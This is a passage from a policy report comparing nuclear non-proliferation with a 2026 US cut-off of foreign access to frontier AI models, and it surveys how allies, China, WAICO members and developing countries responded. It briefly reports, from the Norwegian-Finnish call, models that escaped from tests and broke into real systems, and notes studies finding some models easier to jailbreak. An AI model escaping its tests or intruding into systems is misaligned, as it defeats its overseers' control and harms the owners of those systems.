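| South Korea | American loans and protection, 1970s | Gave up a weapons programme | None | Kept the alliance |
| Taiwan | American fuel and support, 1970s and 1980s | Gave up a weapons programme twice | None | Kept American support |

### The states that gave up

South Korea started its nuclear weapons programme because it doubted American protection. President Nixon announced in 1969 that Asian allies should take more responsibility for their own defence, and in 1971 he withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country. President Park Chung-hee responded with a secret programme, which he curtailed under heavy American pressure (Lind and Press, 2025). South Korea had arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, but it cancelled the purchase in January 1976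 after American officials warned that the deal would endanger both the wider relationship and loans for a power reactor.

Taiwan had a similar motive. Jang (2023), in *Dealing with Allies' Nuclear Ambitions*, attributes both programmes to a hostile neighbourhood and fear of abandonment by the United States. Under American pressure, Taiwan promised in 1976 to stop work on extracting plutonium, but later resumed secret research. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear official who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States, and Washington made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor. The United States could do this because it supplied most of Taiwan's weapons and fuel for its power stations.

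Both countries still knew how to build a bomb, and *Nuclear U Turns* (2006) judged that either could restart its programme relatively quickly. The pressure had changed their decisions, which could change again if the American guarantee weakened.

Bell and colleagues (2023) list West Germany and Sweden, along with South Korea and Taiwan, as states that the United States persuaded or forced to give up nuclear programmes. They also credit the United States with persuading Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the weapons left on their soil after the Soviet collapse. These cases differ from those of Britain and India, which built substitutes for what others withheld. South Korea and Taiwan already had protection that they could lose.

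### Why successful pressure is hard to see

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, has made the main statistical case that pressure is more effective than it appears. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), he counts 22 cases in which the United States used sanctions against a nuclear weapons programme already under way. The sanctions succeeded in only three of them (14%), as Matthew Fuhrmann recounts in *Roundtable XI-9*, a published debate about the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

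But this count leaves out states that never started because they expected to be punished. Fuhrmann compares this to judging speed limits by the number of tickets police write, without counting the drivers who slow down. A government that starts a programme despite expecting sanctions has already decided that the bomb is worth them, so sanctions will mostly fall on the states they are least likely to dissuade.

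An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 40 states want a bomb, and 30 of them depend on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters 27 of those 30. The other 13 states start programmes, and sanctions stop two of them. Counting only those 13 gives a success rate of 15%, although the policy stopped 29 of the 40 states, or 73%.

Miller tested this argument on countries from 1950 to 2000 in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He found that after the late 1970s, states that depended more on the United States were less likely to start a nuclear weapons programme. By then, Congress had passed laws that cut off aid to countries seeking certain nuclear technology, which made the threat of sanctions believable. From then on, only insulated, inward-looking governments pursued the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan fit the theory because they began earlier,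 when they had little reason to expect punishment. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile, nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

The same problem can make pressure look more successful than it was. Suppose that 20 of the 27 apparently deterred states in the example never wanted a bomb. The policy then stopped nine of the 20 states that did want one, or 45%. Researchers can't easily tell a deterred state from an uninterested one, because neither starts a weapons program.

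Other changes in the 1970s also make the effect hard to isolate. Julia Macdonald notes in the same debate that the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricted the market just as the sanctions laws passed. Fuhrmann suggests that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 may partly reflect the influence of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although Miller's result holds when he accounts for treaty membership. Andrew Coe argues that the book neglects the Soviet Union. If Washington had let its friends get the bomb, Moscow could have let its own friends do the same. Both superpowers were better off holding everyone back, and they cooperated to do so.

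Coe's argument is encouraging for a US–China council on AI because it shows how two rivals might cooperate against third parties. If the argument is right, American pressure alone also achieved less than Miller's figures suggest. If China kept supplying the states that the United States tried to restrain, the record since the 1970s would be a poor guide to what American pressure could achieve.

Threats and rewards fail when the other side expects the same treatment whatever it does. Washington eased its pressure on Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 because it needed Pakistani help. Coe adds that offers of help failed with Pakistan and France because both expected the help even if they kept their programmes. Miller (2019) concludes that governments that give up a programme should get prompt and meaningful relief from sanctions, without having to settle every other dispute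 first.

### Does withholding the technology work?

Sanctions penalize states for having a technology, while export controls make it harder to get. The evidence on export controls is mixed. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that states that received sensitive nuclear assistance were more likely to acquire weapons. This suggests that refusing such help makes states less likely to acquire them, though suppliers may also have helped the states most determined to succeed.

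R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer, is more sceptical in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He argues that small teams could build simple centrifuges, the spinning machines now used to enrich uranium, with 1960s technology. Export controls could therefore slow many states but not stop them, and motives explain more about who got the bomb. The two findings are compatible if foreign help mainly saves time. Argentina and Brazil succeeded without the help they wanted, but it took them years, and by the time they could have moved towards a bomb, their governments didn't want one.

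India's rocket engine is the clearest case of a long delay, with controls holding back a civilian industry for two decades. But the engine was a weak candidate for a missile, so the delay may have done little for security, and the case is a poor test of whether such delays are useful.

The comparison table can't give a success rate either. Its cases are well known partly because the excluded state succeeded, and states that never tried, for example to build their own space station, are rarely written about. The cases show that capable, determined states can replace what others withhold, but they provide little evidence of how many other states would try.

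### What carries over to AI

Few states excluded from a closed AI group could afford to keep up alone, because they would have to keep paying for new models. A crude atomic bomb built in 1952 was still a dangerous weapon ten years later, whereas an AI model can fall far behind within a year. But matching last year's best models is much cheaper than leading, and Chinese developers have matched them with far less compute than their American competitors.

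Most excluded states also wouldn't need to build anything, because they can download a Chinese model. A country content with an open model a few months behind the frontier could have a substitute almost immediately. Nuclear history offers no close parallel. Pakistan got help with its bomb from China and later sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, but no government ever offered a working bomb to anyone who wanted one.

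AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear bombs. Soviet spies obtained a bomb design, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only chips to run it. Chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium because few companies can make the best ones, but manufacturers sell millions of them for ordinary business use. Outsiders can also learn from a model's answers, which has no equivalent in bomb-making.

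A state's dependence on a patron probably matters as much for AI as it did for the bomb. Miller's results suggest that states close to the United States would comply with a credible threat and that insulated rivals would not, so a closed group would have the most influence over the countries it has least reason to fear. Giving up AI would also be a larger sacrifice in one respect, because a country without good models might fall behind in medicine, industry and defence at once, whereas South Korea could give up the bomb and still run a modern economy under American protection. It would be easier to persuade a state to give up only a single dangerous ability, such as models designed for cyberattacks.

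A group has this leverage only if it supplies outsiders with something it can withdraw. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that states with civil nuclear power were no more likely than others to seek or get weapons. Their reactors attracted monitoring, and they had more to lose from sanctions. If AI works similarly, a country that trains its models on rented American chips is easier to watch and to punish than one that Washington has already cut off.

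AI differs from these earlier cases most in speed. Six years passed between the American law and the British bomb, and the United States took about as long after India's first test in 1974 to make its sanctions policy routine. Open AI models currently trail the best closed ones by months. Pressure that begins once a rival model is nearly finished would have odds of success like Miller's three in 22, so a group would have to announce its conditions long before it needed them and spare the countries that met them. The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came without public warning and applied to every foreigner, whatever their government had done.

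## How did American allies respond when they lost access in 2026?

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treated Australians and Germans the same as Russians, so it was a rare test of how friendly states react to exclusion. The test was mild, because the order lasted only 18 days, Anthropic's American customers lost both models too, and other strong models stayed on sale. Allied governments mostly complained and negotiated, much as they had when Washington restricted AI chips a year and a half earlier.

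### The chip tiers of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, while adversaries such as China could buy almost none. Most other countries faced a cap that they could raise only by negotiating with Washington, according to Fortune (2025).

The rule put ten European Union members, including France, Germany and Spain, in the top tier. The other 17, listed in the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), were in the middle tier. Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO allies of the United States, therefore faced limits that Spain did not.

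The European commissioners for technology and trade protested the same day. Their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and said they looked forward to talks with the next administration. The three Baltic foreign ministers warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" in the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*. The European Parliament scheduled a debate for February without a vote on a resolution. Some of the loudest critics were American. eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions* mentions the chip designer Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association.

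In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Polish foreign policy institute PISM expected Poland, one of the capped countries, to notice little in the short term, but thought the caps could later make it harder to develop advanced models there.

The caps never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule (Steptoe, *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The second reason is similar to the allies' complaint, but a new president and a powerful domestic industry also wanted the rule gone, so we can't tell how much the protests contributed.

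The allies had four months to object before the 2025 rule was due to take effect, but they had no warning before they lost access in June 2026.

### The G7 at Evian

The leaders of the G7 met in the French resort of Evian on 15 June 2026, three days after the order. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would exempt chosen countries or companies from the American limits, so that they could use the models to strengthen their cyber defences. An exemption for countries would resemble the top tier of 2025, whereas an exemption for companies would let Washington admit a single French bank without giving the French government any more influence. In either form, the scheme offered access to the models but no vote on their release.

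According to a Reuters report in Japan Today, French President Emmanuel Macron said that wider access to Mythos was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. This was a soft threat to take business elsewhere. European customers had few equally good models to switch to, and the closest substitutes were Chinese. Macron also had a commercial interest in the argument, since the French developer Mistral would gain from doubts about American suppliers.

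Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. She said it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models, since "our financial systems are interconnected", and praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. Her point about finance is sound, because a break-in at a large European bank could quickly cause losses in New York. The Commission had also appealed to American self-interest in January 2025. It had few other arguments, because no treaty entitles Europeans to use an American model.

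In their joint statement, the G7 leaders tasked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts with assessing how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. This did not restore anyone's access.

Macron expected progress on access within weeks. The ban ended on 30 June, which removed the immediate reason for the scheme, but the underlying problem remained because Mythos 5 was still limited to selected partners and Washington could still issue another order. By September, Britain could not test the newest version of Mythos. Whatever came of the Evian talks, they had not secured reliable access even for Britain, a G7 member with unusually close ties to the American developers.

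### Britain loses its early look

Those ties run through UK AISI, the government body that tests frontier models. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) point out in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that it was the only organisation outside the United States with early access to Mythos in the spring. They thought this access gave Britain influence as well as a security benefit. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, told CEPA, an American think tank, that the institute's partnership with the US government was "very robust".

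In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners got the models, and had followed this policy "with every new frontier model", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

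Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either American officials had already finished with that model, or the policy was less uniform than the official claimed.

Putting American systems first also has drawbacks for Americans. British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and a second team of testers may find flaws the first missed. According to CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release.

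The British government reacted quietly, insisting that it was still working closely with Washington and calling Britain a "world leader in AI security". Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations that week, presenting Britain as an honest broker between other countries, and an open quarrel with President Trump would not have helped. Trump still dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

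Britain lobbied in private. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position, and the next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan also credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives. It is unclear whether the administration set any conditions, because the news came from the British side and spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

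Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

Britain's success is hard for other allies to copy. Britain had spent three years building the best-funded institute of its kind, and American companies benefit from the institute's tests. A country without such testers would have had less to offer. Access for testing is also narrower than access for use, and the reversal did not let British banks use Mythos 5.1.

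Britain also took some steps that did not depend on Washington. Narayan announced a task force to protect government systems from attacks, and said that two pilot projects using frontier AI had found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. The Telegraph expected him to announce amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says only that Britain was considering how to use legislation for this purpose.

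### Should intelligence partners come first?

The June order made no exception for Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in an arrangement called Five Eyes. Neither Australian security agencies nor Australians working on AI in the United States could use Mythos, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. Trahan, the Democratic congresswoman behind the FRONTIER Act, said after the November midterm elections that the administration had been wrong to withhold the model from these partners and that Australia should get priority access. Her party had just won a majority in Congress, but the administration still controls export licences.

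Five Eyes governments already trust one another with secrets and have systems for vetting staff and handling classified material, so giving them a dangerous model would be less risky than giving it to a larger group. But Five Eyes leaves out many of the countries that need protection. Only four of the 18 allies in the top tier of 2025 belong to it, so the other 14, including Japan, France and Germany, would drop to a lower tier. Those countries would probably object, as Poland did in 2025.

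David Wroe of the Australian organisation Good Ancestors wants his country to be first in line for access, but he understands why American companies and officials are careful about granting it. He would like the United States to build AI infrastructure in trusted countries, including Australia. Anthropic is considering Australia as one of several possible sites for its second group of training data centres. Hosting one would bring Australia investment and perhaps some goodwill, but little control over the models, because Anthropic would still be an American company and have to obey an order from Washington.

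Japan has stayed close to Washington. It was in the top tier for chips and helped found Pax Silica, yet the June order cut off Japanese users along with everyone else. At an online meeting on AI safety that Macron hosted in November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for closer exchanges on assessing risks and pointed to the expertise of Japan's own safety institute. She also stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). This lets Japan cooperate on technical work without criticising American policy.

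### Could the allies build their own?

The EU began its most expensive response, buying computers, before the ban. At the time of the Evian summit, the European Commission had recently presented plans for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres meant to give Europe its own supply of computing power. It had also proposed laws to strengthen European cloud, AI and chip companies. Five days after the ban, Reuters described both as existing policy.

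Europe's planned AI computing sites are large by European standards but small compared with those at the frontier. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) expected five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. They put EU commitments to these and the EU's other public AI computers at over €20 billion. Each gigafactory would have about half as many chips as xAI's Colossus had in March 2025, although newer chips would be faster.

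The blueprint projects that the leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, roughly what the EU has committed to all its sites together. That is probably too low, because the blueprint puts the leading cluster of 2025 at $3 billion, while Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware of Colossus alone cost about $7 billion. If costs doubled every year from $7 billion in 2025, the leading cluster of 2028 would cost around $56 billion, more than twice what the EU has committed.

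The blueprint, which Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, therefore proposes that middle powers pool their resources. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio. (Its first author, Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, is not MIRI's David Abecassis.) The blueprint argues that if a country without its own frontier models relies on American or Chinese ones, the supplier can cut it off, take its data or raise the price, and that if the country avoids them, it falls behind economically and militarily. In a joint project, countries could instead share the fixed cost of training a model, as European countries do for the physics laboratory CERN, and guarantee every member access to the result.

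The paper warned of a "full cut-off" about seven months before it happened, which makes the first danger it describes look less theoretical. Its case that the project would succeed is weaker. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This count includes people who grew up in Europe or India and now work in California, whom the project would have to persuade to move. The paper also cites DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that clever methods can make up for a lack of computers. Both companies spent less than their American rivals, but their models were also less capable.

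A joint project that ended up a few months behind the frontier would only match the open models anyone can already download. Abecassis and colleagues reply that defence planners and power companies shouldn't rely on open models, because licences can forbid military use and governments may stop the release of stronger models for security reasons. The risk of governments stopping releases is serious, though the decision would now lie mainly with Beijing, since most of the best open models are Chinese. Even then, users would keep the models they had and lose only future improvements, which is less disruptive than losing a service overnight. The strongest reason for the joint project is therefore security of supply, and governments would have to decide whether that is worth tens of billions of euros.

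Canada has made a similar idea part of its foreign policy. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in London in October that like-minded countries should form coalitions to build and govern AI together. In June, the government had reportedly accepted American leadership of a coalition, so it appears to want both kinds of coalition.

### The Norwegian-Finnish call

On 21 September 2026 Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb published an appeal by middle powers. In the text, which is on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories make three requests:

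- Companies should accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

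Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The first list had 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Some, such as Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, would not fit into a coalition of democracies. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number at 21 countries and the Commission. In October, Chatham House still reported 20 countries and the EU.

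The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call at its launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The call therefore lacked the two states that could block most frontier releases and several of their most important partners. Burnham wanted to broker his own global agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, which may explain why he did not sign.

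Støre said the call responded to warnings from people at AI companies, so it should not be counted as a reaction to the June ban. The text mentions models that had escaped from tests and broken into real systems, but it does not demand that the United States guarantee access to its models. The closest passage is a general wish not to widen the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI. If companies and governments followed the call, releases would probably become slower and more restricted, though outsiders would have more say in how models were released.

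The call is also not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it neither creates an agency nor defines the thresholds. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, complained that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He argued that the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing laws, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. This criticism applies most to the European signatories, because the Commission has had the power to restrict or withdraw models since August.

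### Macron's call from Paris

Macron's November meeting led to a second appeal, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Only six states signed it: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All but France had also signed the Norwegian-Finnish call. Britain, Japan and the United States did not sign, although the British and Japanese leaders and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

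Fewer states but more companies backed the Paris Call. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google and Meta did not. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts ten companies, while Libnanews counts seven. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, warn others early about dangers and shut down their systems when something goes wrong. The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties.

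In June Macron had warned that customers would reject AI that someone could switch off, but in November he asked developers to make sure they could do so. The two positions are compatible if he objects only to a foreign government using the switch without consulting anyone. However, the Paris Call doesn't settle who may order a shutdown, so a future American order could use the same mechanism.

### Who committed money, law or staff?

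The table separates what each response committed from whether the June ban caused it.

| Response | What it committed | Did the June ban cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| G7 talks on trusted partners | Officials' time | Yes |
| British lobbying over UK AISI | Ministers' time, backed by an existing institute | No, the September request did |
| British cyber measures | A task force, and possibly a law on reporting breaches | Unclear; they are meant to protect against attacks |
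| European gigafactories | More than €20 billion, together with other public computers | No, the plans are older |
| Norwegian-Finnish call | Nothing binding | No, it followed warnings and break-ins |
| Paris Call | Promises by companies, without penalties | No, it concerns safety |

Talk was the only response that clearly resulted from the ban. The largest sum had been proposed before June, although the ban may have made it easier to defend in budget negotiations. Britain's response was the most successful because Britain had paid for staff years earlier.

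The allies' behaviour is consistent with governments that keep using the group's models while slowly paying for an alternative in case access ends. It is also consistent with governments that were annoyed for 18 days and then moved on. Over the next few years, a government that has lost trust will probably put new money into computers or joint models even if Washington behaves well, while one that was only annoyed will probably do so only after another cut-off. The events of 2026 don't show which explanation is right, because most governments set their budgets once a year and large data centres take years to plan and build.

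## How have China, India and other developing countries responded?

When the United States cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, China was already preparing an international AI organisation, and Chinese companies were already publishing good models that anyone could download. Many developing countries have taken up one or both of these alternatives, but few have turned away from American technology. India has refused to join the Chinese organisation, though its companies use Chinese models.

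### From a speech to 37 members

China stressed national sovereignty and wider access to AI in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. On 26 July 2025, almost a year before the American ban, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at an annual AI conference in Shanghai.

Beijing used the ban's timing well. On 17 June 2026, five days after the order, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China was "accelerating" the new organisation and invited every country to join. G7 leaders were then finishing talks in Evian about which trusted partners might get American models. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) describes China as offering free or cheap models. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented the organisation as a response to developing countries' wish to close the digital technology gap. However, China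 may have been hurrying to meet the date of the next Shanghai conference, which was already due in July.

On 16 July, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table follows the list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European office in Beijing that follows Chinese technical standards. The list counts Russia as Asian.

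| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
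| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

A Chinese government-linked centre estimates that the members cover nearly half of the world's population and territory. Ordinary population figures give a lower share, about 40% of the world's people, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

The American ban may have helped WAICO gain members at the margin. In May, *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, reported that developing countries used China's AI products but had not backed its new institutions. Two months later, many of them signed. The ban may not be the whole explanation, because Basu also called the proposal light on details, so governments had little to endorse in May. But in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies argues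 that after Washington's rapid changes of policy, China might look like the more predictable partner.

### What members get

WAICO has a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Any state can join, and the Council can admit other states and organisations as observers. Its work is training people, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, also lists common technical standards and support for open-source software as part of WAICO's work.

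None of these tasks includes testing a frontier model or delaying its release, so WAICO is only loosely a rival body. If an American-led group withheld a model, WAICO couldn't supply it, and its members have no more say over a release by DeepSeek or Moonshot AI than over one by OpenAI. Neither the Foreign Ministry's announcement nor SESEC's summary includes a budget or the Council's voting rules. In early August the organisation was still settling its leadership.

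The most concrete benefit so far is President Xi Jinping's pledge of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, reported in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The number is small. Even if every place went to WAICO's other 36 members, each would get about 28 a year. Xi also announced regional cooperation centres and an AI-based weather warning system.

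Blablová thinks WAICO mostly brings together work that China already does with individual countries. She expects it to help China find customers and build support for its positions at the UN. Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 is more worried. He argues that a body that trains officials and sets technical standards can gradually make state control of information look normal, so China doesn't need WAICO to replace other institutions.

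Their views are compatible, and Caster's concern could apply even if WAICO's meetings achieve little. A government that installs Chinese systems and sends its engineers to Shanghai for training may adopt Chinese technical standards without voting on them. But the members' laws and politics vary widely, and Basu notes that a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on internet governance did not fully persuade developing countries.

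### Measuring where WAICO fits

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the planned organisation with 14 other AI institutions and agreements. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they finished their draft in June, before the signing. They scored how strongly each founding text emphasises certain themes, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of the scores:

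orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

They also scored breadth of membership from 0 (a club) to 1 (a universal body), and formal structure from 0 to 5, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The table shows about half of their cases.

| Institution or text | Orientation | Breadth | Formal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
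| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN panel and dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to combine universal membership with a focus on sovereignty and development. Of the other initiatives they map, only China's from 2023 combines the two, and it is a declaration rather than an organisation. They think WAICO is best suited to be a place where developing countries agree on a position before taking it to larger forums.

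The scores support a weaker version of this claim. UNESCO's recommendation also has full breadth and a positive orientation, so the corner is empty only if it starts above +1. The formula also treats rights and sovereignty as opposites. It adds three themes but subtracts only two, so a text that strongly emphasised all five would score +1 and one that mentioned none would score 0. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that others might score the texts differently and that they have not formally tested whether independent coders would agree.

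The draft's predictions are more useful, because they can now be checked against the signing. It predicted that WAICO's members would come mainly from developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, and they do. It predicted no political test for entry, and the agreement reportedly has none. It also predicted little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2020 around human rights and democratic values, and only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. Their dual membership shows that a state doesn't have to leave a Western organisation to join the Chinese one.

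### China's complaint about exclusive groupings

On 16 November 2026, a journalist asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about the San Francisco Declaration, the agreement on AI supply chains that the United States and nine partners had just signed. VOA paraphrased her as replying that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings. In July, Xi had similarly criticised the "overstretching" of national security and warned against putting one country's security above that of others.

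The complaint has some basis. WAICO is open to any state, whereas China can't join Pax Silica by applying. But China also restricts technology exports when that suits it. Since 2020 it has required an export licence for some AI methods, such as those behind TikTok's recommendations, and in 2025 it introduced controls on rare earths. In January 2026 its Commerce Ministry began reviewing whether Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company that had moved to Singapore, complied with export rules.

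China censors chatbot output at home and limits the transfer of data abroad. *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published by India's World, quotes Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, who therefore describes Chinese openness as "openness to the diffusion of Chinese capabilities". Other countries may adopt Chinese technology, but they do not gain an equivalent right to sell AI services in China.

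China also negotiates on AI with the United States alone. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after Mao's remarks, and WAICO's other 36 members had no part in the two governments' AI dialogue. That dialogue is much less restrictive than the American ban because it doesn't decide who gets a model. But if it led to joint limits on releases, China would be helping to run the kind of closed body it criticises.

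### How far Chinese models have spread

A Chinese model is more useful than a seat in Shanghai to a country that has lost access to an American one. India's World reports that weekly use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models, more than doubled to 25 trillion tokens (words or parts of words that a model reads or writes) in the last week of June 2026. That was 78% more than the use of American models, which implies about 14 trillion tokens for American models and a Chinese share of 64% of the combined total.

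The OpenRouter figure doesn't show that most of the world's AI use is Chinese. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and it doesn't count people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly or who run downloaded Chinese models on their own computers. The ban may have contributed to the increase, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable that week and GPT-5.6 was open only to selected partners. Without a breakdown by country or a longer series, we can't separate the ban's effect from that of low prices. The figure is also second-hand, from an article that the magazine prepared with AI assistance.

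The evidence on individual countries is better but older. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Outside China, DeepSeek had its largest market shares in countries such as Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where American services are restricted or unavailable. Those market shares fit the idea that exclusion drives people to Chinese models, but most Africans had legal access to ChatGPT, so price must matter too.

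Chinese models have drawbacks that buyers may overlook because of the low price. Basu warns that a model may censor topics such as the right to protest, no matter which country it is used in. Blablová cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. Users who have the weights can retrain a model to remove some of the censorship, but adding reliable safeguards is harder. Few ministries in poor countries have the staff to do either.

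### Why do Chinese companies give their models away?

Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, argues in CEIAS's collection that China has a national strategy to make open-weight models the world's default, which would take customers and pricing power from American companies. At the July conference, Xi urged the world to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI.

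The companies also have commercial reasons to publish their models. A little-known developer can win users cheaply this way. A foreign bank that wouldn't send its data to a server in China may still run a Chinese model on its own machines, and a developer short of chips can let others pay for the hardware. These reasons don't depend on Chinese policy. Meta also published the weights of its Llama models while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

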